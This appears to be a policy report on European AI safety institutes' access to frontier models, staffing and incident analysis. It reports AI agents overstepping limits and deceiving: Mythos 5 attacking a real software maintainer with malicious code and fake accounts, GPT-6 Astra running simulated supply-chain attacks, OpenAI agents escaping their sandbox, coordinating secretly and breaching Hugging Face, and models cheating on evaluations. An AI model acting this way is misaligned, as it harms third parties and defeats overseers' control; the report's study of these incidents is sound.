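| Gap within the country | No public rule on what UK AISI must tell the NCSC | No public deadline for passing findings between members | No public rule on who leads or on the use of developers' secrets |

The table shows who has authority but not how quickly they can use it. A cyber agency can publish a warning within hours. The AI Office would normally have to ask questions, evaluate the model and give the developer a chance to respond, and attackers may move faster than that. According to Deutschlandfunk's *BSI-Lagebericht* (2026), the BSI rated the threat as "tense to critical" for the first time when it presented its annual report in November 2026, and interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said there was less and less time to close known flaws before an attack.

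Warning the hospitals about a cyber finding therefore matters more at first than forcing the developer to act. Hospitals can disconnect or repair the software whatever the developer decides, and a repair also protects them from the next model with the same ability. The PHP shutdowns of October 2026 showed the drawbacks of this approach. The approach works badly for biological misuse, where there may be nothing to repair and the developer's safeguards are one of the few defences.

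This makes the lack of power over developers before release the most serious gap in all three countries. Wählisch warns that without a formal way to turn evaluations into action, the German institute could do impressive research that changes nothing. This is a fair concern about findings that only the developer can act on, but it is too pessimistic about cyber findings, which the BSI can use even if the developer ignores them.

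Liability could close part of the gap. BSI president Claudia Plattner has said developers might have to answer for the consequences if they fail to prevent uncontrolled attacks by their systems, according to dpa-AFX. A company that released the model after an institute's written warning would then take a financial risk. But a court could act only after the damage was done, and the hospitals would need to prove which model the attackers had used.

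## Who decides whether a European institute can test a model?

The developer decides, unless the US government intervenes. The British, French and German institutes have no legal right to see an unreleased model. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also cut off foreigners from models already on sale. How much an institute can learn depends on its access, which ranges from a login that any customer can buy to a copy of the model.

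### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What testers can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, with all safeguards on | Whether an ordinary user can get dangerous help | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
| Version with some or all safeguards removed | How capable the model is, and which safeguard stops which request | How the product behaves for the public |
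| Internal documents and records | How the developer trains and guards the model, and how the model arrived at an action | Anything the developer leaves out |
| Model weights (the parameters that make up the model) | How the model works inside, and whether retraining removes its safeguards | Filters that the developer runs separately from the model |

Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, show why it matters which version testers get. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants. Some had all the safeguards of the public product. One lacked the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous biological requests, and another lacked both the classifiers and the model's trained refusals.

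The variants with full safeguards refused every request for help with evading biological screening. An early variant without the classifiers rarely refused, which showed that nearly all the refusals had depended on the classifiers. Testers with only the public interface would have seen refusals and had no reason to worry. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every time, even without the classifiers.

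SecureBio received the model on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That was enough time to repair one safeguard, but it would be very little time to study whether the model helps untrained people in a laboratory.

Internal records also help explain why a model did something. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test, agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute later studied the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text it produces while working on a task, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Testers repeatedly told the model that the target was a real person, but it attacked just as often, and its reasoning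 wrongly treated the target as simulated. Without that text, the institute would have known much less about what led to the attacks.

Access to a model's weights would give an institute the most independence. It could run the model on its own computers, keep a fixed copy and repeat a test a year later. It could also ask secret questions without sending them to a company's servers, which matters to a defence laboratory because a question about a nerve agent may itself be classified. Developers have good reason to refuse, since nobody can get a stolen copy back. There is no public sign that any developer of a leading closed model has given the model's weights to any of the three institutes.

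### From voluntary agreements to the June order

The voluntary agreements began with the expectation that Britain and the United States would share the work. When the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST announced that the institute would work closely with its British partner to give the companies feedback on safety. The agreements gave European institutes no right they could enforce if a company or the American government changed its mind.

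UK AISI had worked with Anthropic for years and could test Mythos Preview in April 2026. Germany had not yet decided to found an institute, and its government initially had no access to the model.

The European Union also wanted access. In June, The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to receive Mythos. ENISA did not comment despite repeated requests, and there was no official confirmation that Anthropic or OpenAI had agreed to such cooperation. The report is therefore weak evidence that any EU body could test the model then.

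On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with additional safeguards. Five senators set out the sequence of events in the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

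The senators wrote that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak. The department told Anthropic it was using its powers over exports of technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency, according to a news report republished by the office of US Representative Liccardo. Dawn reported that experts on export controls doubted these powers applied, because customers use such models remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. A court might have agreed with them, but Anthropic complied at once and negotiated, so the legal doubts did not keep the models available.

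Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) reports that a British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had already tested both models before their release. The order therefore came too late to prevent those tests, but it showed that an institute's access to the public interface, which normally requires no permission, also depends on decisions in Washington.

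### The September request

Early in September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing of a model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The institute confirmed in a letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

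Ticong notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the British institute had previously been able to test Mythos 5, even though that model was also limited to selected US organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the British government has publicly explained the difference.

Politico offered a possible explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. It cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI,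 Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately. The British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. Officials from both governments described the request, so it is well supported, but neither government confirmed it on the record.

If the reports are accurate, the White House wanted to test the models first and did not seek a permanent ban on sharing them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the US official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American reviewers had already finished reviewing that model.

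Even a short delay could make testing much less useful. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public release. If an American review took up two weeks of a similar period, a British team might still find a flaw, but the developer would have little time to fix it before launch.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the parliamentary committee that the institute's relationships allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". An institute can test such a range and still miss the model that ministers most need to know about.

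On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in a speech that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government published the speech as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The Tribune quotes him as saying that Britain had worked with the US government and the developers for weeks to "retain access", including at a royal gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

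Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the request Politico had reported was to OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement was therefore weak evidence that those two companies were sharing new models again. According to The Indian Express, he also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The institute published better evidence about OpenAI on 1 December, in its test results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its testers used a new simulated company network, Zero Energy, which had no deliberately built route for attackers, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of tokens. The testers had expected the network to last for months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş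 siber testini beş saatte*.

OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of the model. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, which they could not have done through the public interface. OpenAI was therefore still giving the institute special access after the September reports. It is unclear from OpenAI's statement when the testing took place, and the results appeared two weeks after the public launch. By early December, no similar public confirmation had appeared for Mythos 5.1.

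### Does dependence keep an institute quiet?

An institute may soften its criticism to keep its access, as Wählisch worries, even if the developer makes no threat. Staff could choose a safer subject, delay a report until after a launch or describe a serious flaw mildly. They would know that the developer can turn to other outside testers. Google DeepMind (2025), for instance, listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the partners that test its models.

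The British government depends on the companies for more than access to models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the government announced about $134 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab in October, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to twice that amount in credits for using their models. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, was previously the prime minister's AI adviser. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked the government whether it would review its rules on moves like his. These ties give ministers more reasons to avoid a quarrel with the companies, though none of this shows that a company influenced an evaluation.

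The institute's defenders can reply that it has often published unwelcome findings and still been given later models to test. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic still let it test Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June.

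OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) GPT-6.2 Astra even though the institute had reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations. The earlier model had created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated software projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

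The institute published its investigation of Mythos 5 on 23 October, and Anthropic released its own analysis the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the test from one point in the transcript and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These figures supported the institute's main finding, though the company added that the safeguards on its general-release models had been off during the test and that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

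In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States. The White House's reported request is a simpler explanation for such a broad restriction than retaliation against the institute, although the timing would fit retaliation, since the institute had identified the Mythos 5 incident in August.

The published cases leave part of the argument untested. Outsiders can count the critical reports that appeared, but not the ones that staff never wrote. The findings may also have harmed the companies less than they appear to. A developer can point out that the testers had removed the model's safeguards, and a report that a model beat the government's hardest test is also publicity for the model's capabilities. Testers would need more courage to advise publicly, before a launch, that a company should not release its product.

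In the June debate in the Lords, one peer said the institute had found ways around the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that the institute had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on the risks. If the peer was right, the institute found the problem and told the developer, but could not make it delay the release.

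On this evidence, fear of offending developers looks like a smaller threat to the institute than a decision by the US government. That fear is still worth guarding against, and the institute could do so by committing to publish at least a short summary for every model it tests, within a fixed time after the model's release. Staff would then not have to decide each time whether to risk displeasing a company, and a missing summary would be obvious.

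### What a legal right to access would change

The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation and fine a developer that refuses. But the EU AI Act applies to models on the European market, and in 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so the office probably could not have demanded access to it. Developers are most likely to restrict their most dangerous models in this way, so the office's power is least likely to cover the models that governments have most reason to test.

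An American order could also conflict with a European demand for access. If the AI Office had demanded access to Fable 5 on 13 June, its European staff would have been among the foreign nationals the US government had just barred, and Anthropic could not have obeyed both authorities. It would almost certainly have obeyed the US government, which could have punished it more quickly, and accepted a dispute with Brussels.

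The power is more promising when a model is on sale in Europe but its developer does not want it examined. The testers would then not need the company's goodwill and could criticise it freely. However, the power belongs to the Commission, so INESIA and AISI Deutschland would benefit only if the AI Office appointed their experts to carry out an evaluation or shared what it learned.

A British law on compulsory access would have much the same limits. It could stop a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not force the company to let Britain test a model that it sold only to Americans.

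### What open-weight models can replace

Once an institute has downloaded an open-weight model, neither the developer nor the White House can withdraw it. Testers also get the deepest access to open-weight models, because they can examine the parameters, remove the safeguards and repeat a test as often as they like. But the two that AISI tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks.

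If that gap holds, open models would have matched Mythos Preview (announced in April 2026) between August and November, and would match GPT-6 Astra (released in September) between January and April 2027. This is only a projection from two models, but MLex reported that a senior official at the institute also expected open models to catch up with Mythos on cybersecurity within months.

Germany and France can accept a delay of a few months for much of the work. Their engineers could use open models to build test networks, learn how to run agents safely and compare their methods with Britain's. They could then point to this experience when a developer asked whether they could handle an unreleased model. The Chinese origin of GLM and DeepSeek matters little for this purpose, because the institutes would be running them in an isolated laboratory, not relying on them in a hospital.

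Testing open models is a poor substitute for testing a new closed model when a minister needs a warning about it, because by the time an open model can carry out the same attack, criminals can download it too. The gap between open and closed models was measured on cyber tasks, and may be wider or narrower for biology.

They are an even poorer guide to how a closed model will behave. In Anthropic's analysis, Mythos 5 began the unsanctioned attack in 83% of runs, while none of the other three models did so in more than 13%. If models tested under similar conditions can differ this much, an institute cannot infer how one model will behave from another with a similar cyber score, and has to test the model itself.

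Some British politicians would prefer Britain to have its own model. In the June debate Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed that the institute lead a team to train one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Government testers could then inspect it fully, but a model built so cheaply would be unlikely to match the models that worry them.

The minister made no commitment to fund it. She told the Lords that the government aimed to build strength in technologies that other countries cannot do without, especially AI hardware. If that succeeded, the US government would have more reason to keep British testers informed. But it would take years, and the institute needs access to models that companies will release in the next few months.

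## How long does it take to staff an institute, and what slows it?

Germany's institute had staff to advise ministers about two months after the decision to found it, because people borrowed from the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur had started by early August 2026. In December, it still lacked the in-house specialists it needed to test unreleased models. On 27 October, the German government had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

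### From the decision to the first result

An institute has to get through roughly eight stages, though not always in the same order.

| Stage | UK AISI | INESIA | AISI Deutschland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision | April 2023 for the taskforce, November 2023 for the institute | January 2025 | 8 June 2026 |
| Budget | £100 million for the taskforce in 2023 | Unclear | No concrete long-term plan by 27 October 2026 |
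| Legal form | Unit within a ministry from the start | Joint structure from the start | Undecided |
| Head | First technical leaders in 2023 | Two steering offices, no named director at launch | No sign of an appointment by December 2026 |
| Recruitment | Expert team within eleven weeks in 2023 | Experts from four members from January 2025 | Borrowed core at work by early August 2026 |
| Security clearance | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
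| Computing power | Priority access to state computers, start date unclear | Shared infrastructure planned in the 2026–2027 roadmap | Unclear |
| First usable result | Date unclear; findings on Mythos within six days in April 2026 | Roadmap after about a year | Date unclear; no BSI test of Mythos by late October 2026 |

Britain recruited its first experts quickly. Bitkom, citing the taskforce's own progress report, says it attracted leading researchers and people from major AI companies within its first eleven weeks. Germany's institute formally launched twelve weeks after the decision to set it up, with a name, a site and borrowed staff but no director.

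The comparison is a little unfair to Germany because the two counts may not start at the same point. Britain also had only a founding team after eleven weeks. Bitkom's figure of more than 250 employees is for the British institute in June 2026, about three years later.

France avoided most of the early stages by borrowing people, and then took about a year to produce a roadmap for them.

The last stage matters most to a minister, who needs a finding to act on. UK AISI could publish results on Mythos Preview within six days because it had spent years building its tests. The BSI had still not tested Mythos itself more than six months after the announcement, according to *Bundesregierung*, an account of two government replies to parliament on the small technology site mobiFlip. That delay is only weak evidence of a staffing problem, because the BSI was still in contact with Anthropic about the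 model in October, and more experts could not have tested it without access.

### What the institutes have to work with

| | UK AISI | INESIA | AISI Deutschland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 250 | None of its own | Borrowed core, size unclear |
| Technical staff | Number unclear | Lent by ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN, number unclear | Lent by the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, number unclear |
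| Annual budget | About £66 million | Unclear | Undecided; proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million |
| Computing power | Priority access to state computers, plus capacity from Nvidia | Shared infrastructure planned | Unclear |

Mint reports that UK AISI got £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. Pralle and colleagues give the same annual figure. Bitkom converts it to just over €76 million and cites the institute's own website, so all three may have used the same source. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last about three years and eight months. The government's promise of another £120 million in October 2026 suggests that spending will rise.

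The British institute's budget of £66 million works out to £264,000 for each of its 250 employees, which has to cover computing, outside research and everything else as well as salaries. A country therefore cannot copy the institute by finding a few dozen posts in an existing agency.

Nvidia, the American chipmaker, contributed to the institute's computing power in October. According to the Austrian magazine *trend*, the added capacity is partly for testing AI agents and developing ways to reduce their risks. The institute gains equipment it might otherwise have had to buy, but Nvidia's customers include the developers the institute tests, so the government should publish the details of this relationship too.

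Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle than people for a new institute's first tests. A closed model usually runs on its developer's computers, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved UK AISI's test network, Zero Energy, using only about $50 of tokens. The engineers who built the network were much harder to find. An institute needs more hardware of its own when it runs large open-weight models, repeats long agent tests many times or retrains a model to see whether its safeguards still work.

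#### Germany's budget for 2027

The German institute is hard to find in the federal budget. The government's draft for 2027 gave the digital ministry €1.44 billion and raised its staff costs from €42.9 million to €76.8 million, according to the Bundestag's *Mehr Geld für digitalpolitische Vorhaben* (2026). That 79% increase in staff costs may not leave money for a new institute. Sascha Wagner, a member of parliament for the Left party, said that a considerable part of the growth in the ministry's core budget came from tasks and money transferred from other ministries.

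Bitkom proposed €75 million a year for the institute, almost as much as the draft budget gave the whole ministry for staff. The draft also included a general savings target of €90 million for efficiency measures. A ministry looking for savings may find it easier to postpone new posts than to dismiss existing staff.

In November the budget committee raised the ministry's total to €1.52 billion, about €72 million above the draft, according to the Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026). None of these totals identifies money for the institute. Such money is difficult to trace because only three of more than 80 items in the ministry's core budget have "AI" in their description, according to *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik. Stephanie Gast Zepeda, of the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, told the site that AI spending is often included in items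 that also fund other things.

Two large sums for AI have other purposes. The digital ministry has €80 million to promote AI applications in administration and business, and the government plans to spend up to €250 million under a framework contract for AI platform services. mobiFlip lists this contract alongside the expansion of the institute.

The digital ministry's budget might not include money for the institute's staff, since the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur employ the people they lend. The two agencies may also become less able to lend more people. The Bundestag's parliamentary notice *Haushalt 2027* (2026) reports that on 16 November the governing parties tightened the targets for cutting posts across the federal administration. Unless the agencies are exempt, they will find it harder to replace the engineers they lend to the institute.

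The only published headcount that gives a sense of scale is for the BSI's Saarbrücken site, which had about 30 employees in 2025. Not all of them worked on AI, and the institute may not have borrowed any of them. Even with all of them, it would have had less than an eighth of UK AISI's staff.

#### France's cyber posts

INESIA cannot employ anyone, so its members would have to fund any new posts for its work from their own budgets. The prospects for this looked poor in December. La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reported that the government was struggling to strengthen the state's cyber services and was creating posts only a few at a time, despite the ambitions of the prime minister's cyber plan and a year of serious intrusions.

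In November, La Lettre had also reported 700 new posts for the judicial police. France could evidently still create posts when a minister made them a priority, but INESIA has no minister of its own to argue for new posts. ANSSI, the member most likely to receive cyber posts, would also need them for its work on ordinary cyberattacks.

### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Pralle and colleagues cite a report by the company Rise, which found that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists had increased by 45% since 2023. A public salary that matched the market in 2023 and had not changed since would now be about 31% below it. Rise sells payroll services, and its figure may not describe the German market well. The figure also measures only the increase, not how far public pay was behind in 2023.

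The British taskforce recruited its founding team in 2023, before most of the rise in pay. A country copying Britain now, such as Germany, would have to offer more to attract people with the same skills, even if it organised the search just as well.

Germany's limits on public pay also make it hard to respond to a rival offer. If the institute needs a ministry's permission to improve its own offer, a specialist who has two weeks to answer a developer may take the developer's offer before the ministry replies.

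Security clearance is a less visible obstacle, because governments vet individuals in private. Bitkom wants Germany to recruit internationally and the institute to gain access to classified material in the medium term. These aims partly conflict, because a state generally finds it harder to check the past of someone who has lived in several countries, and it may not trust a foreign citizen with its most sensitive secrets.

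If security clearance took six months, a new employee could spend that time on unclassified work, such as testing open-weight models or building simulated networks, while staff who already have clearance handled questions about weapons. This division would work well for cyber tests but less well for chemical and biological ones, because a specialist without clearance might be unable to see the questions that make the test useful.

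Engineers borrowed from the BSI or ANSSI have an advantage because the state already knows them and they may already have the necessary clearance. However, the agencies cannot lend skills they lack, and few cyber engineers have studied how language models behave when they detect no sign of being monitored.

Job insecurity also discourages applicants. Until the German government settles the institute's legal form and permanent site, someone who moves to Berlin for a job there might have to move again or change employer within a few years. A fixed-term contract would add to the risk, while an AI developer could offer a permanent post and a higher salary. Researchers used to short contracts might accept these terms, but an experienced engineer with a family would have good reason to hesitate.

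Keeping staff is also a problem. UK AISI recruited from AI companies, and those companies can recruit from it too. A tester who knows how a government examines models is particularly valuable to a developer. Losing one specialist would harm a team of 20 much more than an institute of 250, which is a reason to have at least two people who can run each important test.

### What Britain did, and what Germans propose

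Britain reduced several of these delays. The government funded the taskforce at the start and kept it inside an existing ministry, so it could hire without waiting for a law. According to Bitkom, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, personally helped recruit the first leading experts. Pralle and colleagues point out that the institute pays more competitively than the rest of the civil service. It also has priority access to government computing.

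UK AISI's research also helped it recruit. The institute has published at leading AI conferences and in the journal *Science*. Scientists who join need not work in secret, and can leave with publications that other employers value. Some of the best candidates may care more about this than about another salary increase.

Bitkom's account of the British success leaves out failures because it is meant to persuade the German government to spend money. It also cannot show which measure mattered most, because Britain used them together. Britain also benefited from London's appeal and from recruiting in 2023, when few other governments were looking for the same people. Germany would face more competition today, even if its chancellor telephoned candidates.

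For Germany, Bitkom proposes at least €100 million in total for the first two years, then a long-term guarantee of at least €75 million a year. The lower annual average at the start makes sense because a new institute cannot hire hundreds of good people at once. Bitkom also wants quick hiring, quick approval of computing resources and pay above the public scale. But it expects the mission, the speed of work and the quality of colleagues to attract more people than salaries.

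Under Bitkom's plan to release the money in stages, the ministry would withhold the money until it has a head, but a prospective head may refuse to join until the money is certain. The government could solve this by guaranteeing the salaries of the head and a founding team for several years, and making only later spending depend on recruitment.

In an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, Pralle and colleagues put more weight on the rules for using the money. They favour a GmbH with exemptions like those of SPRIND. Theirs is the better diagnosis of the recruitment problem, because an institute with €75 million that needs months to approve a contract will lose candidates to one with €60 million that can sign in a week.

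Franziska Weindauer, who heads the TÜV AI Lab, said in September that the institute must attract the right people and define its task clearly, and that the government should settle its organisational structure as soon as possible, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur (2026). She expects setting it up to be difficult, based on experience with other institutions.

A motion from the Greens asks the government to develop AISI Deutschland into an independent testing body and to give the BSI, which lends staff to the institute, more staff, money and technology, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). Parliament referred the motion to committees on 13 November. More staff at the BSI would help the institute quickly while it depends on borrowed people, but the two bodies could later compete for the same candidates.

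Germany's engineers can shorten some of the technical work, without new hires, by starting from the software and tests that UK AISI has published. The institute will still need people who can tell when a result is misleading.

At the digital summit in November, the German government also promoted AI agents as a solution to staff shortages in public administration. An institute could use agents to sort test transcripts or write routine code, but should be more careful about using them to judge results, since UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

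### What a year's delay means at the present pace

The cost of the staffing lag depends partly on how fast AI is changing. UK AISI's February 2026 estimate was that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete doubled every 4.7 months. A build-up of twelve months contains 12 ÷ 4.7, or about 2.55, doublings. The growth over that period is therefore:

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Suppose that when a government decides to found an institute, a model can complete tasks that take a human expert 20 minutes. A year later, a newer model could complete tasks that take an expert almost two hours. If the founding team had designed a test whose longest task takes an expert two hours, the newest model would succeed on most of the test by the time the institute had enough staff to use it, and the team would have to build a harder one.

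The result is sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Growth in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | UK AISI, November 2025 | 2.8 times |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, offensive cyber tasks | 4.3 times |
| 5.0 months | Upper end when UK AISI leaves out one model | 5.3 times |
| 4.7 months | UK AISI, February 2026 | 5.9 times |
| 4.1 months | Lower end when UK AISI leaves out one model | 7.6 times |

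These projections are based on past models, and progress could slow or speed up. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded the February trend by May, so sixfold growth may be too low for 2026. Karl Lauterbach, a Social Democratic member of parliament, predicted in September that AI would do most AI development within two years, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*. That would probably raise the growth rate further, but a politician's forecast is weak evidence that this will happen.

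The calculation is most useful as a warning that an institute's tests and plans may be out of date by the time the last member of its founding team arrives. A model that can work on cyber tasks six times as long is not necessarily six times as dangerous, and an institute does not need six times as many people to test it. The figure also does not cover biology or manipulation.

### Is there a case for starting slowly?

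Borrowing core staff from other agencies gave Germany people to talk to foreign institutes and the AI Office within two months. If the government had waited for a permanent director and a new law, it might have had nobody in place during the summer's AI incidents. Borrowing also limits the consequences of a mistake, because the staff can return to their agencies if the government changes its plans.

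Hiring before the mandate is settled could do lasting damage. If the institute filled 100 permanent posts with network security experts and was then given a mandate that included biological weapons, it would have the wrong staff and little money left to fix the problem. Its first employees would also tend to recommend the work they know how to do. Wählisch considers the choice of mandate far more important than the choice of city, and it is also far more important than how quickly the first staff are hired.

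These are good reasons to take a few months to choose a head and a mandate, but much weaker reasons for having no concrete long-term plan in late October, nearly five months after the decision. In June a BSI spokesperson told dpa-AFX that the ministries wanted to move quickly because the technology was developing fast.

The government can also start recruiting before it settles the whole dispute over the mandate. Experts who can build cyber ranges, run agents safely and detect cheating would be useful under both Bitkom's plan and the DFKI researchers' plan. Germany could hire ten or twenty of them now, with a respected technical head, and decide later whether the mandate should cover recruitment software or police databases.

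Staffing the institute's core with engineers borrowed from the BSI is least convincing as a long-term solution. During a serious attack, the BSI will want its best engineers back, just when ministers are most likely to ask the institute what the attacker's model can do.

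## Who analyses an AI incident when the institute is not ready?

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, the two companies did most of the analysis themselves. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack, and OpenAI investigated its own agents. Three outside researchers then examined the records that OpenAI gave them. The German government had decided a month before the attack to found its institute, and launched it five days after the main reports came out.

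### What investigators need

Incident analysis means reconstructing what an AI system did, why it did it and whom it affected. Investigators have to work with the records that survive, most of which belong to someone else. In a planned test, by contrast, staff choose the model, the task and what to record, and can repeat the test if something goes wrong.

Investigators need the victim's logs to see what the intruder did on the victim's servers, and the developer's transcripts to see what the model wrote as it worked. The transcripts are usually the best evidence of why the model acted as it did.

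Investigators also need the exact version of the model, with the same instructions, tools and safeguards. They can then restart it from a point in the transcript and see how often it repeats the behaviour, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Without the model, they can describe what happened but can't estimate how likely it was.

Access to the affected systems lets investigators check whether the logs are complete and whether the intruder left anything behind. The team must understand both intrusion and model behaviour, because a network specialist will notice a stolen password but may not think to check whether the agent treated its target as real, or whether messages from another agent had led it to attack.

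Finally, someone needs the legal authority to demand all this evidence. Police can do so in a criminal investigation, and regulators can within their own fields, but none of the three institutes can.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower initial investigations to give the public the basic facts sooner.

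### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the test, but the agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. They got out of their test environment and found a way to exchange messages. Between the 11th and 13th, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

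Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the agents' behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways to pass.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours, which would usually take days. The commercial models it first tried refused to help because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported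 the attack to law enforcement.

Hugging Face could describe what the intruder had done but could not tell who the intruder belonged to. It thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model, but both guesses were wrong.

OpenAI had the missing information but did not realise it. A security alert on 19 July led it to the agents' activity, and it connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made this connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. By then the agents had spent several more days attacking OpenAI's own research network. If anyone had matched the two companies' information on 16 July, OpenAI might have stopped the agents three days earlier.

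Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that the company missed or did not act on. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face case | Germany |
|---|---|---|
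| 8 June | | National Security Council decides to found an institute |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | |
| 22 July | | BSI and digital ministry comment publicly |
| Early August | | Borrowed core of the institute is at work |
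| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their findings | |
| 31 August | | AISI Deutschland launches |

### What the outside researchers could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released publicly.

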